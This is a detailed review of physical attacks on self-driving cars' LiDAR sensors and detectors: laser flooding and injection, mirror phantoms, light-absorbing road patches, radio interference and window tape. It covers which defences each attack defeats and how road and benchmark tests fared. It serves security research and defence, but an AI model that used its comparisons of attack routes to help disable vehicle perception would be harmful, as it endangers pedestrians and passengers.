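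Several newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses. Manufacturers introduced this to keep LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, but it also prevents an attacker from predicting exactly when each pulse will leave. The sensor's own measurements stay correct because it times each echo from the actual moment of firing. The attacker has to estimate that moment, and an error of Δ*t* moves the false point by *c*Δ*t*/2. If the sensor fires 10 nanoseconds later than expected, the false point appears 1.5 metres too near.

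The size of the variation differs greatly between products. From measured firing intervals, Sato and colleagues calculated how far each sensor's variation would typically scatter a synchronized false point:

| Sensor | Typical scatter along the beam (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Robosense Helios | 1.5 m |
| Intel L515 | 7.5 m |
| Livox Horizon | 26 m |
| Ouster OS1-32 | 33 m |
| Leddar Pixell | 110 m |

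The rear of a car is an almost flat surface a couple of metres wide. With a scatter of 26 metres, its points would spread along the road and leave no outline. With a scatter of 1.5 metres, they would form a blurred cluster about as long as a car, which some detectors might still classify as one. An evaluation should therefore state the scatter in metres, not just that the LiDAR has timing randomization.

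Moving returns below the LiDAR's minimum distance to remove them fails for the same reason as injection. The points scatter, and most would miss the target zone, which is about a metre deep.

Randomizing when the sensor fires does not, in principle, stop flooding, because the attacker doesn't need to predict the timing. If the sensor fires 50 nanoseconds late, another false pulse arrives within the shifted listening period and replaces the echo, and the false distance is random either way. Replay also still works, because the real pulse triggers the copy, however irregular the timing. Timing randomization therefore limits injection to what was possible in 2015, when phantoms could appear no nearer than the attacker's own position.

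Sato and colleagues recommend the feature strongly all the same. It costs no range, poses no risk to eyes and adds little processing delay.

### Why pulse fingerprinting stops flooding only in part

A sensor can also mark its pulses by sending two per measurement. The interval between them changes from one measurement to the next, and the sensor accepts only pairs of echoes with the expected interval. Hesai's XT32 and a few other commercial products appear to work this way. The manufacturers have not published the details, so researchers have inferred them from the emitted light.

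Fingerprinting defeats synchronized attacks even when the firing times are regular, because the attacker cannot predict the next interval. It also rejects most of the pulses in a flooding attack. On the XT32, flooding altered 113 points, about 2% of those in the attacked sector, compared with 78% on the VLP-16.

The remaining 2% are accidental matches. The receiver has to allow a small error in the interval between pulses, or it would reject its own echoes. Nonaka and colleagues give the example of a sensor set to recognize pulses 300 nanoseconds apart that also accepts a false pair 290 nanoseconds apart. A flood contains so many pulses that some pairs fit by chance. Denser floods produce more matches, though a laser that fires too often overheats and weakens. In 2025, Sato and colleagues still removed over 96% of points in the attacked area from sensors with fingerprinting, using an attack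 that requires knowledge of the scan timing.

Fingerprinting protects better against removal than against injection. An attacker who wants to hide a car must remove most of its returns, so a few pulses that match the fingerprint by chance achieve little. But a hundred points on the right surfaces may be enough to create a fake car, because detectors learn to recognise distant and half-hidden cars from that few. Sato and colleagues simulated injection against fingerprinting as strong as the XT32's by randomly selecting about 100 points from the complete phantom.

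A fingerprint with more pulses would be harder to match, but eye-safety regulations limit how much laser power a sensor may emit over a given time. If the sensor uses *N* pulses per measurement, each can have only 1/*N* of the power. The echo from a surface that catches the whole beam weakens with the square of the distance, so the range shrinks to about 1/√*N* of its single-pulse value. The table applies this to a hypothetical sensor that reaches 200 metres with a single pulse and can distinguish 20 different intervals between consecutive pulses.

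| Pulses per measurement | Power of each pulse | Possible fingerprints | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | none | 200 m |
| 2 | 50% | 20 | 141 m |
| 3 | 33% | 400 | 115 m |
| 4 | 25% | 8,000 | 100 m |

With four pulses, random guessing would almost never succeed, but the LiDAR's range would halve. Most developers would probably not accept that at motorway speed, since they need the range every day and the protection rarely if ever. Sato and colleagues suggest avoiding the loss of range with codes that carry more information in fewer pulses, or with wavelengths that the eye tolerates better, such as 1,550 nanometres. Nonaka and colleagues' chip uses the first approach, varying the relative strength of two pulses as well as their spacing.

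Even a perfect code authenticates only the pulse, not the path it took. An attacker who relays the sensor's own pulses also sends back their pattern, and Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that their design needs other defences against this.

### Mirrors

Someone outside the car can use a mirror to redirect the LiDAR's pulses, without needing a laser, electronics or precise timing. The LiDAR then reports a phantom object behind the mirror, just as a car reflected in a shop window appears to be behind the glass.

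Let *q* be a real point, *m* any point on a flat mirror and *n* a vector of length one at right angles to the mirror's surface. The phantom appears at

*p* = *q* − 2((*q* − *m*)·*n*)*n*

*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) bases a defence on this formula. The product (*q* − *m*)·*n* is the perpendicular distance from the real point *q* to the mirror's plane. Moving that distance from *q* in the direction opposite to *n* leads to the plane, and moving the same distance again leads to the mirror image on the far side.

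The sensor's calculation also places the object, *q*, at its mirror image, *p*. The beam hits the mirror at *x*. Every spot on the mirror is equally far from a point and its image, so *x* is as far from *q* as from *p*. By the law of reflection, *x* also lies on the straight line from the sensor to *p*. The beam's path from the sensor to the mirror to the object is therefore as long as the straight line from the sensor to *p*. The sensor calculates position only from the total travel time and the direction of firing, so it reports a point at *p*.

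Take a sensor at position 0 and a mirror 10 metres ahead that faces it squarely. Along the line of travel, *m* = 10 and *n* = −1. For the part of the vehicle directly at the sensor, *q* = 0, so the product is (0 − 10) × (−1) = 10, and

*p* = 0 − 2 × 10 × (−1) = 20

A mirror 10 metres in front of the LiDAR makes the vehicle's own reflection register as an object 20 metres away. The light travels 10 metres to the mirror and 10 back to the vehicle, then returns along the same path. The LiDAR halves this 40-metre total to get the distance. A front bumper two metres ahead of the sensor appears at 18 metres, so the phantom faces the vehicle like an oncoming car.

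The phantom also moves like a car approaching at the vehicle's own speed. When the vehicle drives two metres towards a mirror 10 metres away, the distance to the phantom falls from 20 metres to 16, twice the change for a stationary object. There is no obvious reason why tracking software that checks whether objects move plausibly would reject it.

The pulse is genuine, since the sensor fired it, a real surface scattered it, and it returned after the time the sensor measured. It carries the right fingerprint, and randomizing the timing doesn't affect it because the attacker doesn't have to predict the timing. The mirror does dim the pulse. A mirror with a reflectance of 0.9 reflects 90% of the light on the way out and 90% of the remainder on the way back, leaving 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the light. The phantom is therefore 19% dimmer than the same surface would be over an equally long path without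 the mirror. That difference is too small to identify a phantom by itself, since black cars and dark asphalt reflect far less than white paint. Bouferroum and colleagues note that a test for darkness alone would also flag such dark surfaces.

Mirrors can also hide objects. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) describe a mirror placed between the sensor and an obstacle to deflect the beams. If the beams go up to the sky, nothing comes back. If they go down to the road, the sensor may report a piece of road where the obstacle stands. The attacker in their threat model knows the site and where self-driving vehicles usually carry their sensors, but not the scan pattern or the exact calibration.

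As with replay, the phantom cannot appear nearer than the device that creates it. The LiDAR detects it only where its beams hit the mirror, so a mirror one metre wide at 10 metres reveals at most a two-metre-wide slice of a phantom at 20 metres. As the vehicle moves, different parts come into view, and the phantom eventually disappears past the mirror's edge. A fixed mirror therefore works only on the part of the route where the angles fit, while a laser operator can adjust to the vehicle's movement.

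### Gaps that resemble shadows

A car blocks the laser and leaves an area without returns behind it. Detectors learn to associate such shadows with cars, although nobody intends them to. KITTI's annotators drew boxes even around hidden cars. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues found that 332 of 28,242 cars had no LiDAR points and about 10% had ten or fewer. Training on these boxes rewards a detector for reporting cars where there are few or no points.

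Kobayashi and colleagues exploited this by placing flat materials on the road that send no light back to the sensor. Some materials absorb infrared light, while mirror sheets, which worked best in their tests, deflect it. The missing patch of road looks like a car's shadow, so the detector reports a car that isn't there. Removing returns has the opposite effect in the laser attacks, where it hides real objects.

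As with specially shaped objects, the error occurs in the detector, so the attack depends more on training data than on the sensor. Kobayashi and colleagues demonstrated it on detectors trained with KITTI and do not claim the same success for datasets with other labelling rules. They assume the attacker has access to the sensor's specifications and a detector similar to the target's.

### Interference with the electronics, and tape on the window

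Radio-frequency energy can enter a circuit through its wiring and add a voltage that the circuit processes as a signal. In a LiDAR receiver, a voltage spike looks like an echo regardless of the laser's wavelength. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues found two entry points besides the receiving circuit: the mechanism that steers the beam and the small internal sensors that monitor conditions such as temperature. The steering mechanism determines the direction of each point, which laser attacks cannot change. A false temperature reading could make the device shut down to protect itself. *PhantomLiDAR* describes four effects: noisy points, missing points, added points and a complete power-off.

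Manufacturers already protect sensors against electromagnetic interference because a car's own motors and radios produce it. According to *PhantomLiDAR*, commercial sensors pass strict compatibility tests and use shielding and careful circuit layout, which weaken the effect. An attacker also has to learn how a sealed device works inside, whereas the laser attacks require knowing only its outward behaviour.

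Someone who can touch the vehicle has a simpler option. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) reports that researchers from Munich manipulated LiDAR sensors and cameras by putting a special tape over the window, which they called a perspective-shift attack. The name suggests that the tape bends the light. If so, the sensor would measure the right distance but assign it to the wrong direction. The attacker has to touch the car, so the attack is harder to carry out in traffic than when the car is parked on a street. An inspection before each trip could find the tape.

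The routes differ in what they require and where they fail:

| Route | Effect | Sensor knowledge needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed pulse | Phantom in the attacker's direction | Wavelength | Phantom cannot be nearer than the attacker |
| Synchronized injection | Phantom at a chosen place | Wavelength, scan pattern and current scan position | Timing randomization and pulse fingerprinting |
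| Returns moved below the minimum distance | Real object disappears and leaves a gap | As for synchronized injection, plus the discard distance | Timing randomization and pulse fingerprinting |
| Flooding | Points scatter and the object's shape is lost | Wavelength; scan timing as well for the version that overcomes fingerprinting | Pulse fingerprinting, in part |
| Mirror | Phantom behind the mirror, or a hidden object | Usual mounting position | Works only in directions that cross the mirror |
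| Material that returns no light | Gap resembles a shadow and produces a phantom | Sensor specifications, plus access to a similar detector | Depends on the detector's training data |
| Electromagnetic interference | Noisy, missing or added points, or shutdown | Internal design | Shielding and circuit layout |
| Tape on the window | Distorted measurements | Location of the window | Physical contact |

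## What have such attacks achieved against real sensors and moving vehicles?

In 2015, researchers placed false points in the scan of a stationary LiDAR from one metre away. In 2025, a roadside laser hid a pedestrian from the LiDAR of a car approaching at 60 km/h. Vehicles running open-source driving software have also driven into a hidden obstacle and stopped for phantom obstacles, though only at 15 km/h or less.

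### From one metre to ten

In most of the pre-2025 laser studies that Sato and colleagues surveyed, the sensor was stationary and within 10 metres of the attacker. Petit and colleagues (2015) injected at least 200 points from one metre away by replaying the sensor's pulses. Shin and colleagues (2017) attacked from five metres and predicted the pulses instead, but injected only about ten points. They also ran the continuous-beam test that hid a metal plate.

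Ten points are too few to resemble a car. The 2019 Adv-LiDAR attack raised the number, to 60 according to one passage in Sato and colleagues' paper and about 20 according to another. Blindly replaying pulses did not produce a phantom car in the version of Baidu's Apollo that the researchers attacked, so they used Apollo's own model to calculate an arrangement of points that did.

In 2020, Sun and colleagues presented the first attack designed to fool a trained detector without any access to it. They used about 200 points, arranged like the few returns a LiDAR sensor gets from a distant or half-hidden car.

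The success rates from this period need care because researchers measured how many points they could inject into a real sensor, then added neat patterns of that size to recorded data and counted the phantom objects. Sato and colleagues objected that nobody had shown a laser could draw the chosen pattern. In their study of nine LiDARs, first circulated in 2023 and presented in 2024, they did this on the VLP-16, injecting over 6,000 points that formed recognisable cars, people and even text. This result superseded the earlier point counts only for the VLP-16, which is unusually easy to attack.

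The same study introduced the flooding attack that needs no knowledge of scan timing. It removed more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to hide five cars. These experiments used stationary sensors and distances of up to 10 metres.

Two teams attacked moving vehicles in 2023. The PLA-LiDAR researchers drove alongside their target at the same speed and aimed by hand from up to 15 metres, so the sensor was barely moving relative to them. Cao and colleagues used automatic tracking against a car driving at 5 km/h and reported a success rate of 92.7%. They counted an attack as a success if it removed 90% of an obstacle's points, whether or not a detector would then miss the obstacle. In later tests with a different sensor and detector, Sato and colleagues estimated that an attack must remove at least 95% of a pedestrian's points to hide the pedestrian completely.

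### A car at 60 km/h

Aiming becomes much harder with distance. At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree means missing the sensor by about 1.7 metres, and the tracking method used in the earlier tests on moving vehicles lost its target beyond five metres. In work published in 2025, Sato and colleagues built a system that could follow a sensor from 110 metres and tested it on a private road.

A person drove the car, so these runs measured the output of the LiDAR and the detector, not how a self-driving vehicle would react. A pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane. The laser was at the roadside about 10 metres beyond the pedestrian, so both were in almost the same direction from the approaching car. The researchers drove four runs at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h.

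The attack began at a distance of 110 metres, but Sato and colleagues scored only the last 70 metres before the pedestrian, once the car had reached its intended speed. The farthest scored scans were therefore taken about 80 metres from the laser.

Sato and colleagues tested two versions of flooding. They used the simpler one against a Livox Horizon, which randomizes its timing, and checked the result with the manufacturer's own detector. They used the adaptive version, which relies on knowledge of the scan timing, against a Hesai AT128, which has pulse fingerprinting, and checked the result with the PointPillars detector from Apollo 6.0. The table shows the share of scans in which each detector missed the pedestrian. For runs without an attack, this share is 100% minus the detection rate they measured.

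| Distance from car to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack at 60 km/h | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

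In the Horizon results, the detector found the pedestrian between 20 and 40 metres in every clean scan and almost never under attack. Sato and colleagues' main claim, a success rate of at least 96% down to the braking distance of 20 metres, holds at all six speeds, so driving faster did not protect the car. Closer than 20 metres, success varied between 59% and 97% depending on speed and distance.

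The exact percentages are based on few scans. At 60 km/h a car covers 10 metres in 0.6 seconds, and a LiDAR running at ten scans a second completes six scans in that time. Four runs give 24 scans, so 96% corresponds to 23 of them. Scans from the same run are also closely related, so the sample is closer to four independent trials than to 24. The similar results at the other five speeds make it very unlikely that the effect was due to chance, but 96% is still not a precise estimate.

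The AT128 results are harder to interpret. Beyond 50 metres, the detector found the pedestrian in every clean scan and in none of the attacked ones. At closer range, it performed poorly even without interference. At 20 to 30 metres it missed the pedestrian in 51% of clean scans and 50% of attacked scans, and the miss rate under attack was no higher at any other speed. In the last 10 metres it did better under attack than without, presumably because the runs differed in some other way.

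Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker results at short range mainly to their equipment, which sometimes failed to detect the LiDAR's pulses and so did not fire. They may be right, and they expect they can fix the problem. But the clean runs mean the road test does not demonstrate an effect on the AT128 at the braking distance, and the 96% figure should not be applied to sensors with fingerprinting.

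Tests with stationary equipment suggest that the adaptive attack can do better. Sato and colleagues hid a real car 12 metres from a Hesai XT32, another sensor with fingerprinting, in 98% of scans over 15 seconds. Widening the attack from 20 to 60 degrees reduced the share of points removed from 100% to 90% on the AT128 and from 96% to 38% on the XT32. At 12 metres, a 20-degree gap is just over four metres wide.

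Sato and colleagues also measured the share of the pedestrian's points that disappeared from the Horizon's scans. At 60 km/h, the attack removed 97% of them at 20 to 30 metres, and the detector missed the pedestrian in 96% of scans. At 10 to 20 metres, the attack removed 93%, and the detector missed the pedestrian in 85% of scans. A small change in the share of points removed therefore made a considerable difference to detection, which is a reason to be cautious about studies that report only how many points an attack removed.

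### A phantom wall

Sato and colleagues also injected a phantom wall into the path of a car driving at 60 km/h. The target sensor was a VLP-32c, an older model with a predictable scan pattern. False points appear in pairs on this sensor, but they can still form a flat wall, which needs no finer detail.

The number of false points changed as the car approached:

| Distance from car to phantom wall | Average number of false points |
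|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 248 |
| 40–50 m | 623 |
| 30–40 m | 897 |
| 20–30 m | 1,016 |
| 10–20 m | 676 |
| 0–10 m | 410 |

The often-quoted figure of over 1,000 points applies only at 20 to 30 metres, where the points spanned about 10 degrees. That makes a wall roughly 4.5 metres wide, enough to block a traffic lane. Sato and colleagues conclude that hard braking would be inevitable. This is reasonable to expect for a solid surface that wide, but at this speed they counted points and did not measure a detector's output or a vehicle's braking.

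The threat model of the *ATLAS* benchmark correctly cites earlier work in which researchers injected thousands of points per frame, but the 6,000 points on the VLP-16 came from a stationary sensor at close range. At 60 km/h, the average never went much above 1,000. A simulation that gives the attacker several thousand points against a fast vehicle goes beyond what these road tests measured.

### Vehicles that drove themselves

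Sato and colleagues tested whether a vehicle would act on false measurements by attacking PIXKIT, a vehicle for developing self-driving software, while Autoware controlled it. The vehicle carried a VLP-32c LiDAR and started 40 metres from the laser.

In the removal test, the vehicle drove at up to 5 km/h towards an inflatable model of an SUV. Without an attack, Autoware stopped the vehicle seven metres before the model. Under the simpler flooding attack, Autoware failed to detect the model and the vehicle drove into it. In the injection test, the vehicle was travelling at up to 15 km/h when the phantom wall appeared. It stopped in front of the wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

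The researchers kept the speeds low to avoid damage and because the site was short. Low speed made the attack harder in one respect, because the vehicle needed about 25 seconds to reach the model, compared with about two seconds for the same distance at 60 km/h. A single reliable detection at almost any point in that time would have given it room to stop.

However, the perception software was simple. Autoware grouped neighbouring points into clusters and treated each cluster as an object, rather than using a trained detector. Because this method is not trained to recognise objects such as cars, it should readily accept a phantom wall. The removal result probably applies better to trained detectors, since they also cannot find an object that has lost its points. Sato and colleagues describe these runs but give no success rate, so the runs show that the attack can cause a crash, but not how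 often it would.

Yahia and colleagues tested mirror attacks on a full-size car, a Kia Soul with a 128-beam Ouster sensor on the roof. The car ran Autoware with CenterPoint, the trained detector from the corruption benchmarks.

In their removal test, a traffic cone 50 centimetres tall stood four metres in front of the stationary car. They placed a 60 by 40 centimetre mirror between the sensor and the cone and recorded two runs of about 100 scans at each of four angles. The cone disappeared from the point cloud in every configuration. The LiDAR did not detect the mirror either, whereas it would have detected an opaque board hiding the cone. Autoware's map therefore showed free road where both objects stood. Yahia and colleagues did not let the vehicle drive itself towards the hidden cone, so no mirror experiment shows a collision like the one with the inflatable SUV.

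For the phantom tests they drove towards an arrangement of mirror tiles from 20 metres away, at 8 km/h. The size of the mirror largely determined how Autoware interpreted the reflection:

| Mirror tiles (30 × 30 cm each) | What Autoware reported |
|---|---|
| 2 | Unknown object, low confidence |
| 4 | Car, about 65% confidence |
| 6 | Car, 74% confidence |

The percentages are the detector's confidence in a box, so 74% does not mean that the attack worked in 74% of attempts.

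The researchers had Autoware drive a vehicle through a turn at 8 km/h, past the six-tile mirror. Depending on the mirror's angle, the phantom appeared well before the turn, at the start of the curve or only a few metres ahead. The vehicle stopped each time, most abruptly in the last case. At the angle that made the phantom appear earliest, Autoware labelled it "unknown" but still stopped, so an attacker who only wants to halt a vehicle may not need a phantom that looks like a car. Yahia and colleagues say the vehicle responded this way in every successful attack, but that does not show what share of attempts failed.

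Unlike in the laser runs, the false object here passed through a trained detector before the vehicle braked. These runs also used a sensor from a newer family than the VLP-32c.

### Radio interference at close range

*PhantomLiDAR* reports physical tests of electromagnetic interference on five commercial LiDARs, three of them spinning sensors. All five lost points, even though four randomize their timing and three also encode their pulses. These features did not prevent the loss because they check the light that enters the sensor, and the interference acts on its electronics. The two oldest designs lost the whole point cloud in some tests, and the other three lost only part of it.

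The main weakness of these attacks is their short range. With a stationary VLP-16, the attackers hid a car from PointPillars at up to 5.5 metres, though at that distance only from a narrow range of directions. Within 1.5 metres, they could do it from any side. They could also shut down two of the sensors until somebody restarted them, but only from 30 centimetres on one and 50 centimetres on the other.

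In the moving tests, the attackers tried to hide their own vehicle from a car that carried a VLP-16 and drove at less than 10 km/h. When they followed the car closely along a straight road, the detector missed their vehicle in 436 of 500 scans (87.2%). When they parked at the roadside while the car turned, the detector missed their vehicle in 167 of 200 scans (83.5%), at distances of up to four metres. Each total comes from only five runs. The researchers rate lasers as better at long range and radio interference as easier to aim.

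Interference also added more false points than any laser had, over 16,000 in one scan of the VLP-16. These points formed a ring-shaped wall around the sensor. In a separate test, the researchers injected points in the shape of a pedestrian into two sensors. A milder form of interference shifted distances by up to 10 centimetres. When they simulated that error on KITTI recordings, all five detectors kept more than 92% of their average precision, so small distance errors seem to matter far less than missing points.

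### Physical tests published in 2026

Two papers from March 2026 describe attacks on localization, the software that works out a vehicle's own position from its LiDAR scans. In the real-world test in *D-SLAMSpoof*, a laser attack on a VLP-16 LiDAR caused severe position errors in nearly every attempt, across three localization programs. The sensor was mounted on a rig that resembled a small mobile robot.

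*MirrorDrift* (2026) used a mirror that swings from side to side, so the reflected points keep shifting. In a real-world trial against a recent LiDAR with security features, it shifted the estimated position by up to 6.03 metres, enough to put a car in the wrong lane if nothing else corrected the error. The trial did not measure whether a detector would miss a pedestrian or report an object that wasn't there, but it adds to the physical evidence that a mirror can bypass protections designed to stop laser attacks.

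Bouferroum and colleagues tested their defence on nine real recordings of a mirror attack, but they did not show an attack on a vehicle at a higher speed or greater distance than others had.

### Conditions outside the tests

Researchers still disagree about how practical laser attacks on moving vehicles are. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), which proposes hiding malware inside the sensor instead, describes laser injection from outside as hard to sustain against a moving target because it needs precise aiming, tight timing and continuous contact. Road tests by Sato and colleagues answer much of this objection for removal attacks. Simple flooding needs no timing, and a car at 60 km/h covers the distance from 70 metres to 20 in only three seconds. But injection into a sensor that randomizes its timing remains as difficult as the critics suggest.

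The aiming result depends on Sato and colleagues' assumptions that the road was straight and flat and that they knew the LiDAR's height in advance. They set the laser at that height and adjusted only its horizontal direction. On a 1% slope, a car 100 metres away is a metre higher or lower than it would be on a flat road, and their equipment could not correct for that. They reply that vehicles mostly reach high speeds on flat, straight roads and that earlier researchers had already tracked slow targets vertically. Both points are fair, but none of these tests combined vertical tracking with high speed. The tests also never placed the pedestrian far to one side of the laser, where flooding removes fewer points.

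Yahia and colleagues tested only in clear, dry conditions, and Sato and colleagues report no tests in rain or fog, which would weaken the attacker's light as well as the sensor's.

The number of LiDARs on the vehicle also matters, because the laser system follows only one sensor. Sato and colleagues argue that an attacker could use several systems at once. They also argue that a second LiDAR may not help, because manufacturers avoid having two LiDARs scan the same area, where they could interfere with each other. This is less convincing for newer sensors, whose timing randomization and pulse fingerprinting reduce such interference. Attacking a vehicle whose LiDARs overlap would show whether a second one helps, but the road tests did not include such an attack.

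No single run in the laser experiments combined high speed with automated driving. The car tested at 60 km/h had a human driver, while the vehicle controlled by Autoware moved at 15 km/h or less, had an older sensor and used no trained detector. Sato and colleagues consider a serious crash at high speed very likely to be feasible, but they infer this from two separate experiments.

None of the studies described here attacked a commercial robotaxi. *PhantomLiDAR* acknowledges this limitation and says such a test may need authorisation and cooperation from manufacturers, whose vehicles combine several sensors with additional safety measures. Sato and colleagues saw no major technical obstacle to attacking real self-driving vehicles on public roads, but acknowledged that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have countermeasures. Before publishing, they informed companies that develop LiDAR-equipped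 vehicles. Autoware failed in the versions and with the sensors that the researchers chose, but whether a robotaxi would also fail is unknown.

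## How do current detectors behave when the data are attacked?

In simulated attacks, current detectors reported up to 54% of phantom cars as real. They missed at least half of the real cars that the attacks were meant to erase, and in some settings nearly all of them. These figures come from *ATLAS*, a benchmark that Zhang, Panse and colleagues published in June 2026. Earlier attack studies had mostly tested older detectors such as PointPillars and SECOND. The *ATLAS* results are fairly clear, but the proposed explanation for them is much less certain.

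### Adding phantoms to real recordings

Zhang, Panse and colleagues made twelve altered copies of 195 driving sequences from the validation part of the Waymo Open Dataset, each about 20 seconds long. Six copies contain phantoms and six have missing returns, totaling more than 460,000 point clouds. In each copy, clean and attacked periods of 32 scans alternate, starting with a clean one, so each attack lasts 3.2 seconds and each sequence contains three attacks. Existing laser equipment can sustain an attack for that long, and 32 scans is also the longest history that any of the tested detectors uses.

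To create a phantom, the simulation copies the returns of a real vehicle from elsewhere in the Waymo data, much as an attacker could record the echoes from a car and replay them. It places the copy on the road 15 to 20 metres ahead and up to three metres to either side, turns it by up to about 11 degrees and adjusts its brightness to suit the distance. A phantom classed as "easy" for the detector has 100 to 200 points, a "medium" one 300 to 500 and a "hard" one 500 to 1,000. Even the largest has no more points than Sato and colleagues injected into the scans from a car travelling at 60 km/h.

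Each size comes in two versions. In one, the phantom stays at the same distance from the vehicle, as if the attacker were driving alongside. In the other, it stays at a fixed place on the road and the vehicle approaches it. The fixed phantom is 15 to 20 metres away only in the last scan of the attack. A vehicle at 36 km/h covers 31 metres between the first scan and the last, so the phantom first appears 46 to 51 metres ahead.

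The simulation then works out which points the sensor would have recorded. It divides the scan into 2,651 horizontal directions for each of the sensor's 64 beams and compares each false point with the true returns in the same direction. A false point replaces any true return behind it, which gives the phantom a realistic shadow. In 1% of cases the simulation also keeps the nearest true return, because some LiDARs record two echoes. It discards false points that lie behind all the true returns.

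That last rule makes the attack weaker than it could be. The simulation deletes false points that lie behind a real truck, but a sensor that reports only the strongest pulse would record them if the false echo were bright enough.

Other simplifications help the attacker. The published procedure moves the same set of points through the whole attack and checks them only against true returns. A real car 48 metres away might return about 100 points to this sensor, but a "hard" phantom could keep several hundred. The phantoms also have no timing errors and can take any shape, although Sato's group managed arbitrary shapes only on the old VLP-16. The injection results therefore apply to vehicles whose LiDAR fires in a predictable pattern.

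### Erasing real cars

For a removal attack, the simulation picks a vehicle, follows it from scan to scan and deletes returns in a sector centred on it. The sector is 16 degrees high and between 10 and 60 degrees wide. The chance of deleting each return depends on the width:

| Width of the sector | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 50° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of deletion | 97% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 90% |

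Sato and colleagues obtained these numbers by testing their adaptive flooding attack on a stationary Hesai AT128. The attacker's laser has to fire for longer on each turn to cover a wider sector, so it overheats and loses power.

As in the road tests, the laser doesn't always fire in the simulation. Zhang, Panse and colleagues use a separate random draw for each scan to decide whether it fires, with success rates from the AT128 road test averaged over six speeds. The attack always fires on targets 50 to 70 metres away, but only about 46% of the time on targets 20 to 30 metres away.

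Those rates measure how often PointPillars missed a pedestrian, which is slightly different. At 20 to 30 metres, it missed pedestrians about as often without any attack. The simulation may therefore fire too often or too rarely at short range.

The benchmark counts a removal target only in scans where the attack fired. A miss rate of 100% therefore means the detector missed the car in all of those scans, but it may still have detected the car in other scans during the 3.2 seconds. Twelve consecutive scans take about as long as a vehicle at 60 km/h needs to cover its braking distance. At 25 metres, the simulated attack has roughly a one in 13,000 chance of firing in all twelve.

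Real flooding also leaves scattered noise in the sector, while the simulation leaves an emptier gap, so the benchmark cannot show whether a detector would react differently to the noise.

### The nine detectors

Five of the detectors use one scan at a time. CenterPoint finds the centres of objects on a top-down map and then estimates a box around each. CenterFormer and DSVT use transformers, networks that learn which parts of the input to relate to each other. PHiM processes the scan in sectors as the sensor turns, without waiting for a full rotation. LoGoNet combines the LiDAR scan with camera images.

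The other four use several scans. CenterPoint-4f merges the latest four into one point cloud. MSF-4f and MSF-8f take candidate boxes from CenterPoint-4f, trace each one back through four or eight scans and collect points along the way. PTT also starts with boxes from CenterPoint-4f but stores past boxes from 32 scans instead of old points.

Zhang, Panse and colleagues count an injection as successful if any reported box overlaps the phantom's box with an IoU of at least 0.7. They count a removal as successful if no reported box overlaps the real car's box that closely. This strict threshold raises the removal success rate and lowers the injection success rate. If the detector reports a real car one metre from its true position, the car can count as removed, although the vehicle might still brake for it. The vehicle might also brake for a phantom reported one metre out of place, but that can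 count as a failed injection.

The table shows the clean score and four attack settings. The columns for phantoms use the largest size.

| Detector | Scans used | Clean mAP | Phantoms accepted, moving with vehicle | Phantoms accepted, fixed on road | Cars missed, 20° sector | Cars missed, 60° sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 10% | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (with cameras) | 1 | 68.6 | 12% | 37% | 100% | 68% |
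| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 23% | 33% | 99% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 20% | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 28% | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 29% | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 39% | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 35% | 46% | 100% | 53% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 35% | 50% | 99% | 50% |

mAP barely registers the phantoms. MSF-8f scored 74.1 while accepting 54% of them, against 74.4 on clean data. PTT accepted half and scored 74.9, the same as without an attack.

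The nine detectors accepted smaller phantoms less often, but they still accepted between 14 and 23% of those that had only 100 to 200 points and a fixed place on the road.

Fixed phantoms fooled every detector more often than moving ones did. For CenterPoint the rates were 32% and 10%, even though it uses only one scan and cannot detect motion. The fixed and moving phantoms appear at different distances, so the unrealistic density of the distant phantoms may explain part of the gap, though the paper doesn't test this.

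### Why a wider attack can hide less

CenterPoint missed every target when the attacked sector was 20 degrees wide, but 77% when it was 60 degrees wide. The wider attack deletes 90% of returns instead of 100%. If a car normally gives 1,000 returns, about 100 remain, which can be enough for a detector to recognise it. This fits the estimate by Sato and colleagues that an attack must remove at least 95% of a pedestrian's points.

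A 10-degree sector may also be too narrow to cover a car seen from the side, since it is only 2.6 metres wide at a distance of 15 metres. CenterPoint missed 90% of targets in that setting.

The widest attack still reduces detection accuracy across the whole scene more than the narrowest. CenterPoint's mAP fell from 65.7 to 64.3 with the 10-degree sector and to 60.7 with the 60-degree one. The wider sector also contains vehicles and people other than the target, and they lose most of their returns too. An attacker who wants to hide one car should prefer a narrow sector, while one who wants to disrupt perception generally may prefer a wider one.

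These results depend on the AT128 figures. The same attack removed 38% of returns from Hesai's XT32 across 60 degrees. At that rate, a car with 1,000 returns would keep about 620, and the detectors would probably find far more of the targets. Waymo's sensor is neither of these models, and *ATLAS* doesn't show which of them it resembles. The miss rates for wide sectors are therefore weak evidence of how Waymo's own vehicles would perform.

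### Confidence scores are a weak filter

Detectors give some phantoms high confidence, so a vehicle cannot filter out every phantom by ignoring low-confidence detections. Zhang, Panse and colleagues report that for most detectors and settings, at least 20% of the accepted phantoms had confidence above 0.7, though a graph caption in the same paper gives the share as 25%. PHiM was an exception, giving most of the phantoms that moved with the vehicle a confidence below 0.4. Phantoms with more points received higher confidence.

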